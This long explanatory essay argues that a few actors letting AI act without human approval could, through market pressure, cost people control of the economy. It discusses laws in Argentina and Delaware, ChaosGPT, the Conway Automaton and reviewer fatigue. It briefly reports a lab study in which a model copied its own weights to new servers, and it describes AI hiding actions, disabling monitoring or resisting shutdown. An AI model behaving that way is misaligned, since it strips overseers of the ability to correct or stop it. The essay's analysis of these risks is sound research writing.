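# How a minority that lets AI act independently could cost everyone control

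## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write and run software, place orders, negotiate and make payments. An organisation that uses such a system can have a person approve each important step, or it can let the system act alone. Some AI risk researchers argue that human approval may not last, even if most people prefer it. If a few organisations drop it and do better as a result, their competitors come under pressure to drop it too, and people could eventually lose control of the economy or the state.

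Suppose ten logistics firms compete for the same freight, and all of them use AI to set prices, draft contracts with hauliers and choose warehouse staff from the applicants. In nine of the firms, a manager approves each price, contract and hire before it takes effect. The tenth lets its AI act without approval, so it can give a quote in one minute instead of half a day, and it no longer pays managers to approve decisions. Customers who want a fast quote or the lowest price move to it. The other nine owners can then drop approval too, or keep it and lose business until the tenth firm buys their trucks. Either way, AI systems whose decisions nobody reviews end up running nearly all the freight, even though nine of the owners never wanted this and the tenth may only have wanted a few more contracts.

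### The five premises

The argument behind the example has five premises:

1. Some actors (companies, states or individuals) will let their AI systems act without human approval of each important step.
2. Doing so gives them an advantage over rivals who keep approval.
3. The advantage spreads the practice. It may spread by replacement, when actors using unsupervised AI grow while others shrink or fail, or by imitation, when actors copy their rivals to avoid falling behind.
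4. Once the practice is widespread, people have lost control of what they delegated, and getting it back is hard.
5. Nothing stops the process in time, whether law, agreement, technology or public resistance.

Removing any one of these conditions would change the outcome in the freight market. If all ten owners refuse to drop approval, the process never starts. If the AI's mistakes cost more than the managers did, the tenth firm brings the managers back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reversal at the payments company Klarna. Its customer-service AI reportedly resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its staff, but service on unusual cases got worse and the chief executive promised to hire people again. The parallel is loose, because Klarna had replaced workers rather than removed an approval step, but it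 shows how an early advantage can mislead a firm.

The advantage could also be real but limited to part of the market. The tenth firm might win every customer who needs a quote at three in the morning, while the rest still prefer a supplier with a person on the telephone. Most of the market would then keep human approval. Or the practice might spread to all ten firms, but the owners could have managers approving contracts again within a week, so they would have delegated a great deal without losing anything they couldn't recover. A regulator might also require a human signature on every haulage contract before the third or fourth firm has followed the tenth.

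An argument that needs five premises to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the five were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. But they are not independent, because a large advantage makes it more likely that somebody will seize it, speeds up the spread and shortens the time anyone has to intervene. Doubts about the size of the advantage therefore weaken the other premises too.

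The opening premise, by contrast, is easy to satisfy. If each of ten owners had an independent one-in-ten chance of dropping approval, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 65 per cent. With a hundred owners, it would be above 99.9 per cent. The argument concerns a minority because a large cautious majority does not prevent the first step. Whether that majority stays cautious depends on what happens afterwards.

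None of the five premises requires an AI system to seek power, deceive anyone or resist being switched off. In the freight market, each system may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise argue that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it. But a supporter who assumes obedient AI has more to show at the fourth premise. If every system faithfully serves its owner, the owners still collect the profits and can decide how to spend them, so the supporter has to explain how people have lost control of anything important.

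### Control, and two ways of losing it

Human control means the practical ability of people to direct an AI system, to correct or stop it, and to take back what they delegated to it. An owner with the legal right to switch off a firm's AI has little practical control over it if switching it off would bankrupt the firm within a month.

Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They complain that much of the literature on losing control of AI never establishes what control is. On their account, one must always ask who is in control and at what level. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Similarly, the owner of the tenth firm has given up control over which haulier gets which contract but may have gained control over the firm's profits. The nine other owners still approve every contract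 but are losing the ability to keep their firms in business.

By this definition, people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a court that can no longer do its work because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Their definition is too wide to settle the present argument by itself, since it counts ordinary competition, such as a firm losing an order to a cheaper rival, as some loss of control. The narrower definition keeps attention on what people have delegated to AI. But it is still useful to ask who has lost control and at what level, because a sentence such as "humans have lost control of the economy" can describe very different situations. Humanity has no central authority that could lose control in a single act. Chin and colleagues expect any such loss to come from many local delegations that add up, often rational ones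 for the people who make them.

A grant of autonomy is a deliberate decision to let an AI system act, spend or decide without human approval of each important step. It can happen in stages. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a company whose staff check an AI system's work carefully at first and stop after months of finding nothing to correct. The company later makes further grants of autonomy when it gives the system open-ended tasks and, with them, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

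AI is supervised if a person reviews its important actions and can block them, and unsupervised if nobody does. A system with a formal approval procedure is still unsupervised if nobody carries out the review. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea ran a promotion for a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. A generative AI tool had reportedly produced the slogan. According to the press reports that Chin and colleagues collect, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, some signed off without opening the attachments, and staff added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. Nobody at the company had decided to let AI write its advertising unsupervised, so counting only explicit grants of autonomy would miss cases like this and understate how much AI acts without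 review.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If nobody at the freight firms checks the contracts for a week but the managers can return the week after, the firms have not lost control in this sense.

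Loss of control can be active or passive. It is active when AI systems act to undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people stop exercising control or can no longer do so, without AI systems working against them. This may happen because decisions come too fast or are too complicated for anyone to review, or because people trust the system so much that they stop checking it. The five premises lead to passive loss of control.

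The distinction between active and passive loss of control affects which evidence counts. Bengio and colleagues discuss the active kind and leave the passive kind to a footnote, which refers readers to a later section on human autonomy. They name three conditions for active loss: AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Laboratory tests for deception or sabotage provide evidence about the first two conditions, but the freight example depends only on the third. Within deployment, it depends most on what Bengio and colleagues call permissions, the authority to take actions such as starting a financial transaction. They expect competition to influence these deployment decisions because safeguards such as narrower permissions take time and money.

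### Two scenarios it resembles

In the most familiar story about dangerous AI, a system escapes against its developer's wishes. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Researchers had presented the code and weights to the model as its own. The owner of the tenth freight firm, by contrast, handed over the decisions on purpose and is pleased with the result, so neither stronger containment nor an AI that followed its owner's instructions more exactly would help. Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient against the process they describe. The two dangers are still connected, because a system that already has a bank account and no supervisor would be able to escape more easily.

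The argument also differs from the fear that one actor will seize power with AI that obeys it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a state that uses AI to gain what they call a strategic monopoly on power, leaving its rivals subject to its will. Most people would have lost control in that world, but somebody would still have it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that calls for limits on highly capable autonomous AI, lists loss of control and the concentration of power in a few giant companies as separate threats. In the freight market, no owner gains power over the others by commanding the AI. If all ten drop approval, they may keep the market shares they started with but have no managers.

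### A short history of the idea

Writers had described parts of this process before anyone set it out at length. In 2016 the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values. The AI researcher Andrew Critch took up that idea, among others, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which tells several versions of a story about automated companies that trade with one another. The order of events varies, but in every version people end up unable to stop the companies.

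The phrase in that title names a process that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, in the freight case, persuading the tenth firm to restore approval may achieve little, because the third or the seventh can take its place. Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to turn the whole group round than to hold back one member.

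Hendrycks then recast competition among AI systems as a form of natural selection and warned that companies and countries that resist delegating to AI will lose out to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues extended the reasoning from companies to states and culture. They also gave the plainest statement of the second premise, that firms that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage and might even become uncompetitive.

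Two months later, Hendrycks and colleagues included the idea in a strategy paper on national security, which lists three routes to lost control. In the structural route, society gradually yields decisions to automated systems until it cannot do without them. In the intentional route, a person deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. In the accidental route, AI systems design their own successors faster than anyone can supervise.

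The argument about a minority combines the intentional and structural routes. A few people deliberately let AI act independently, and market pressure then spreads the practice to everyone else. In the intentional route that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a rogue actor releases an AI to do harm, and they hold that a single release could be enough. The owner of the tenth freight firm, by contrast, means no harm, and the owner's decision would have no large effect if nobody followed it.

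These works rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on invented scenarios, which Hendrycks labels hypothetical. Critics have focused on what the scenarios omit. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual loss of control, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. But past technologies provoked organised resistance and political conflict, and Jedlička expects AI to do the same, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

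This objection challenges the fifth premise. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated it, arguing that companies that gain from replacing people will spend some of the gains on influencing governments and public opinion, which makes resistance harder to organise. Jedlička gives good reason to expect resistance, but not to expect that it will come early or succeed. The same paper lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms, and these can protect a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. A drivers' strike against the tenth firm might restore approval within a week, but the same strike would achieve much less once all ten firms had dismissed the managers who knew how to price a load.

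## Who lets AI systems act on their own, and why

The process starts when someone lets an AI act without human approval. By 2026, people had done this for reasons ranging from profit to mischief, and the reason affects whether they later restore oversight. An owner who wants higher profits will bring human managers back if the unsupervised AI loses money, but someone who thinks AI systems deserve independence may keep paying to run the AI despite the losses.

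### The motives

Profit is the motive in the freight example and the easiest one to find. Patrick Callahan chairs a Delaware committee on the business uses of AI. In June 2026 he told the committee that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions) access to stock trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet. The agents may still need approval to trade, so this may not be a full grant of autonomy. Some executives also want to be first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants it to become the first big company run by an AI, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

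An actor that has fallen behind has a further reason to let AI act on its own. If it copies the leader's careful methods, it will probably stay behind, so a riskier method can look attractive even if its average result is worse. Argentina's plan for companies without human staff partly fits this pattern. In the opinion piece *Para jugar el Mundial Tech, necesitamos reglas de juego*, Beato (2026) argues that a modern legal framework and a stable economy could make the country a significant technology centre in its region.

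Other people let AI act on its own out of curiosity. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage alone. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Many individuals do it for convenience. OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps, and can read email and run commands. Its users decide how much it may do without asking, and most of them probably want to spend less time on email, not to change the economy.

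A few people act out of attachment to AI systems, or because they believe the systems have rights. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was a person. He invited a lawyer to talk to it, saying that LaMDA had asked for one. Google called his claim unfounded and fired him. Lemoine never gave LaMDA money or power to act. *AI Agents Don’t Need Delaware C-Corps. They Need Nostr Citizenship* makes a more practical proposal. The essay argues that society has no separate category for autonomous software and keeps treating it as a company instead. It proposes a "citizen agent" with an identity on Nostr, an open network for publishing messages signed with cryptographic keys.

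Some go further and hold that AI should succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), argued for this in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient instead of taking pride in them, and advised people to prepare for succession rather than resist it. Someone can hold this long-run view without letting any current system act on its own, but they have no reason to see the loss of human control as bad.

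The best-known case of apparent malice is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a free program that made the language model GPT-4 plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, and switched on its "continuous" mode, which removes the request for approval before each action. The user then gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The program searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent and posted threats on Twitter, but did little else. The user may have been joking, so the case is weak evidence that people want AI to do harm, but better evidence that when a program can run without human approval, somebody will run it that way with the worst goal they can think of. Its failure is not very reassuring, since it reflects the abilities of a 2023 model.

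Only some decisions to let AI act independently put pressure on rivals to do the same. If a shop lets AI manage it as an experiment and loses money, its competitors have no reason to follow. But experimenters and believers will try things that a cautious business would not pay for, and if one of them finds a profitable arrangement, other businesses can copy it.

### The Conway Automaton

One project combined several of these motives. On 17 February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced on X "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank reported. Wen called the software the Automaton and published its code for anyone to run.

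According to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, a user installs the program and gives it a name and a "genesis prompt", the first instruction. The program creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and obtains access to a computing service. A language model then repeatedly receives the current balance and history, decides what to do, uses a tool and observes the result. The tools let the program run commands on a Linux machine, offer services on the internet, register web domains and send money. The program can also rewrite its own code while running. An automaton that does well can start a copy, put money in its wallet and write the copy's first instruction.

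The automaton is supposed to earn the money to pay for its computing. It pays in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows an ordinary currency. A payment standard called x402 lets it do this without a person co-signing each step (TBPN Digest, 2026). When its balance falls, the automaton switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. If the balance falls further, it does little except look for income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

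Wen's reasons are partly commercial and partly principled. The documentation says that the most intelligent systems ever built cannot buy a five-dollar server, and that people have built minds that can think but have not let them act. It also says that the need to earn is a kind of discipline, because an automaton can survive only by doing honest work that others pay for voluntarily. Three rules that the program cannot edit forbid it to harm people or to deceive, and require it to create real value. The rule against harm takes priority over the program's survival. The user who created an automaton may inspect every change it makes to its code.

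This is unsupervised AI under the definitions used here. The creator can read the records afterwards, but nobody reviews the program's purchases or new copies of itself before it makes them. Locking the file that holds the rules stops the program from rewriting them, but it does not make the underlying model follow them. A ban on fraud is also hard to rely on when the program will shut down unless it finds money soon.

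Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong", as quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. He objected to taking AI out of the human feedback loop and argued for AI that gives people more power instead, according to CryptoRank. This criticism applies whether the Automaton fails and fills the internet with rubbish or succeeds and leaves people with less influence over what it does next.

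Another critic doubted that the software was independent at all. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, described an open-source "body" attached to a closed-source "vital system". The documentation supports the complaint. Automatons run on Conway Cloud, the project's own computing service, which also gives them access to models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Any of these suppliers could cut them off, so control over computing and payments may be a practical way to limit such software.

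The Automaton project is strong evidence that people will let AI act on its own, but almost no evidence that doing so is profitable. Within days it had more than 18,000 registered agents, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Outsiders also launched a token named after the project, whose total market value briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. But a registration shows only that somebody started an agent, and the token's price reflects speculators' hopes rather than the agents' earnings. The documentation gives no figures for income, or for how many agents covered their costs and kept running. It does include a command that lets a creator add five dollars to an agent's balance, so even an agent that runs for a long time may depend on its creator's money.

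### Why a minority is likely

The calculation for the ten freight owners also works for larger groups and much smaller probabilities. If N actors decide independently and each has probability p of dropping approval, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1 per cent and N is 1,000, that chance is 63 per cent. Anyone with a computer can run a program such as the Automaton, so N in practice is probably in the millions.

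Someone who lets an AI system act on its own need not be selfish or malicious. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on a private estimate of whether it would do good. The person with the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group takes the step more often than it should, even if its members judge correctly on average.

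In a simple model, five developers each decide whether to publish an unsupervised agent that would do one unit of harm. Their estimates of its value are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, and each developer publishes if their own estimate is positive. A single developer makes that mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer does is 58 per cent in a group of five and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgement of the others instead of acting on their own. If nineteen other capable developers have held back, that is some evidence that publishing is a bad idea. But this advice works only on people who want the best result for everyone, and not on a freight firm owner who just wants more contracts.

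The weakest assumption in both calculations is that actors decide independently, because many depend on the same suppliers, laws and fashions. Suppose there is an even chance that the main AI companies block unsupervised use completely, and that otherwise each of 1,000 actors has a 0.2 per cent chance of granting autonomy. The average probability is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one grant falls from 63 to 43 per cent. Grants also become more clustered, with two expected rather than one if the companies do not block them. The rush to register automatons was such a cluster, since one announcement reached thousands of people at once.

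Shared suppliers could therefore prevent the first step more effectively than widespread caution could, but only with near-complete coverage. If a block reached nine actors in ten, but the other 100,000 could use openly available models and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of letting AI act independently, about a hundred would still do so.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

Laws are another reason that people's decisions to let AI act on its own are not independent of one another. When a legislature makes it easier to run a company with AI, everyone who can register a company there becomes more likely to let AI act on its own. Two governments worked on such laws in 2026, both through a company form rather than by recognising AI systems as people.

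President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed the "non-human corporation" in the *Financial Times*. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* summarises it as a company that would need no human shareholder, owner or director. The government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. The bill provides for an automated company, which needs no employees for its ordinary operation, and a decentralised autonomous operating company (DAO), whose governance and operation depend on a software protocol. *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) traces the plan to an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic.

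Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets. But according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), the plan involves more people than Milei's pitch suggests. Even a DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The opening article of the government's May draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), still defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a business and share its profits and losses. In law, though, a "person" can be another company. The bill would also let single-member companies take part in other single-member companies, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Somebody looking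 for the human behind a business might have to work through several layers of companies.

The government presents all this as economic freedom. Paula Taddei Farfán, one of the officials who defended the bill before a Senate committee in June, said it would encourage investment and reduce regulatory costs. She also said the state would stop presuming to know better than private individuals how to organise a business. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the hearing ended without a committee recommendation. The bill was still in committee in late September.

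Critics concentrate on who would answer for harm. The business newspaper El Cronista asked who goes to prison, or who pays, if the AI commits fraud or bankrupts the company. It also asked whether an AI could invest its own money or would always need a person to supply it. Oscar Soria, a co-founder of the think tank The Common Initiative, told Pessarini that legal personality for an autonomous AI was irresponsible, dangerous and possibly humanity's last idea. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's companies regulator, thinks the press has exaggerated the bill and points out that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina. He would still give AI legal personality in order to regulate it, according to the title of his interview in Perfil, *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). A separate proposal in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización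 Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies, but it includes human responsibility in its title and covers identifying the companies' real owners.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Its plan is narrower than Argentina's but gives AI a more explicit role. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention".

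An AIC could pursue any lawful business except banking, and could sue and be sued in its own name. It would have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company but not another AIC. The member would receive the profits, would have to name an individual as its representative, and could alter the agent's abilities and training. If the AIC lost its AI manager, the member would have to run the business personally and appoint a new AI agent within 30 days, whereas in an ordinary company a person might take over from a failing machine for as long as necessary.

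The member would not normally be liable for what the AIC does, provided the company had adequate capital at the time. The member would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. The member must also keep adding capital whenever the company needs it, and creditors can enforce that duty. If read literally, the duty could cost a member far more than the original stake, so the protection may be weaker than people assume when they argue about it publicly.

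The state would first test these companies in a regulatory sandbox, a programme that relaxes some rules for approved participants. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could take up to 24 months. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut down their AI agent, and the Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the company dissolved. During a test, an AIC could deal only with organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. It would have to tell them that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it. These conditions would preserve a good deal of human control as defined here. People would not approve each decision, but they could correct or stop the agent, at least while AICs are few and small.

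Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, defended the plan in *Fortune*. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), they argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a ban would probably fail. If the United States provides no legal way to do it, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A legal identity would at least make the agent's conduct traceable and give injured parties somebody to sue. The argument is reasonable for businesses that want to obey the law. It is weaker for somebody like the creator of ChaosGPT, who would be unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the state's Attorney General.

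The plan's supporters also have a stake in it. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that one of the article's two authors would run the programme and the other founded the firm that is building it. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot. The principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. He conceded that this included running a small nuclear power plant, but did not believe a company would try it.

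On 26 October Representative James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to demand documents about the plan. Comer argued that it would help owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by their AI. He also raised the concern that opaque interests were using state AI initiatives to shape regulation against their competitors, as Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026) reports. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such initiatives. In mid-November the bill was still a draft, and supporters expected to introduce it in the legislature in 2027.

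### Bans, and competition between jurisdictions

Other American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the ability to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. The laws list AI with animals and natural features, which suggests that legislators were thinking as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers as about AI.

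These bans might not stop an AIC. In Delaware's plan, the legal person is the company, as companies have long been, and the AI agent only manages it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the problem more directly, because it would also forbid AI systems to serve as directors, officers or managers.

There is good evidence that governments want the business. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". In April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin. Meyer answered "On it!" and linked to the sandbox. Earlier, when the state announced the initiative, Patibanda-Sanchez told AI companies in a statement published by Delaware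 News that Delaware was "where you want to be".

There is much less evidence that governments are weakening human control to compete with one another for businesses. Delaware had begun work on its sandbox before 2026, so it was not copying Argentina's bill. Neither government had passed its law by late November, and there is no documented case of a business moving to escape a requirement for human managers. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands already recognise organisations governed by blockchain software, but Mentat notes that their laws still assume a human is involved at some point.

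Permissive rules could also spread through agreements between regulators. Delaware's draft would let the sandbox committee make agreements with regulators in other states and countries, under which each side could admit companies the other had authorised. Delaware could then admit companies authorised under a looser standard abroad without a new vote in its legislature.

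## When dropping human approval pays

A law that lets an AI manage a company puts pressure on other companies only if the AI-managed company outperforms rivals whose human managers still approve decisions. The second premise is that dropping human approval gives a company this advantage. It probably does in some kinds of work, but in others it would lose the company money.

### Two separate gains

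Besides faster quotes and lower wage costs, the tenth freight firm gains volume, because its AI can handle more quotes than the managers could read, including at night and at weekends. Less attractively, the firm also benefits from having no manager to refuse a deal. An AI told to cut costs might sign a contract with a haulier that a manager might have turned down because its price was suspiciously low.

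The nine cautious firms use AI too, so they already work faster than a firm that does everything by hand. Only the further gain from removing human approval puts them at a disadvantage. A study that compares people who use AI with people who don't therefore gives little support to the second premise, even if it finds a large difference.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they join the main program. Ten months after the order, the number per developer had reached 2.09 times its earlier level. The paper estimates that AI multiplied output by at least 1.5 and may account for the whole increase.

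The second gain looks smaller. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command, or it can run in "auto mode", in which an automated check blocks only risky commands. Among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure may overstate the effect, because the customers chose the mode themselves and the keenest users probably produce more anyway. Engineers at some of these companies still review the finished work, so human approval has moved to the end of the job.

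### A model of the choice

Suppose each task is worth v dollars and a serious error costs L dollars. Without approval, the AI completes n_u tasks a day and makes a serious error in a fraction e of them. With approval, it completes n_s tasks, each review costs c, and the error rate falls to e′. Dropping approval pays when

n_u(v − eL) > n_s(v − c − e′L)

Suppose each task is worth $10. An AI can do 1,000 a day alone, but a human reviewer can approve only 100, at $4 each. Serious errors occur in 0.5 per cent of tasks without review and 0.1 per cent with it. If each serious error costs L dollars, the unsupervised firm earns 10,000 − 5L dollars a day and the supervised firm earns 600 − 0.1L. Dropping approval therefore pays when an error costs less than about $1,918. If an error costs $2,500, the unsupervised firm loses $2,500 a day while the supervised firm earns $350.

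Much of the unsupervised firm's lead depends on the assumption that its rival has only one reviewer. With ten reviewers, the rival could also do 1,000 tasks a day. At equal volumes, the condition simplifies to c > (e − e′)L, so dropping approval pays only if review costs more than the losses it prevents. The break-even point falls from $1,918 to $1,000.

| Profit per day | L = $500 | L = $1,000 | L = $1,500 | L = $2,500 |
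|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, 1,000 tasks | $7,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | −$2,500 |
| One reviewer, 100 tasks | $550 | $500 | $450 | $350 |
| Ten reviewers, 1,000 tasks | $5,500 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $3,500 |

So when an error costs between $1,000 and $1,918, dropping human approval pays only if the rival cannot find enough reviewers or the reviewers take too long for the customer.

All these figures assume that the firm pays for its own mistakes. Suppose instead that an error costs $2,500 but the firm bears only 30 per cent of that, or $750, and customers or strangers bear the rest. The firm then earns $6,250 a day without approval, compared with $525 with one reviewer and $5,250 with ten. Other people lose $8,750 a day, so the work still causes a net loss of $2,500 a day. But the firm has no financial reason to bring its managers back. Liability rules largely determine the firm's share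 of the cost.

The numbers are invented, and a real firm would also have to subtract the cost of the AI. He and colleagues found that monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The formula still shows what evidence to look for: how many errors human reviewers catch, how much work they delay, how often AI fails when left alone, and who pays.

### How much human reviewers add

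In experiments, a person and an AI working together usually don't outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better where the person was stronger than the AI and worse where the AI was stronger.

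Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the result has held up. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

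This does not prove that firms should remove the person. In some of the tasks, the person outperformed the AI. The experiments also covered many kinds of collaboration, not just a person approving what an AI proposes, and they measured performance on the task rather than rare and expensive accidents. A reviewer who makes the average decision slightly worse can still be worth the wage if they stop one disastrous payment.

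Anthropic tested that kind of review before it changed Claude Code's default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company, gave them coding work and, partway through, replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

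In the payoff model, reviewers prevent four out of five serious errors. If they prevented only 13.6 per cent, the break-even point for the firm with ten reviewers would rise from $1,000 to about $5,900, and review would cost more than it saved in most of the cases in the table. The experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic was also explaining why it wanted to replace manual approval, but its records of ordinary use suggest that the problem is real. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

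Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people review carelessly. A more useful comparison is with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work, 39 per cent of which users reject. People seem to review quite seriously when asked about a few important decisions, but badly when they have to approve dozens of small ones.

Many users drop approval out of habit rather than calculation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarising an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. That study,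 *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), concluded that people still gave Anthropic's models less latitude than the models could handle.

### Reviewers as a bottleneck

The assumption that reviewers limit output is realistic, at least in software. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance.

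The company dealt with this mostly by relying less on people. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent, and approvals without comment became a larger part of the reviewers' work.

Quality did not visibly suffer, as developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and reveals little about how hard the code will be to maintain. No division of the company kept full human review, so nobody can say how much the company gained from relaxing it. Still, a manager there would have seen output double with no obvious problems, and that kind of experience persuades firms to continue.

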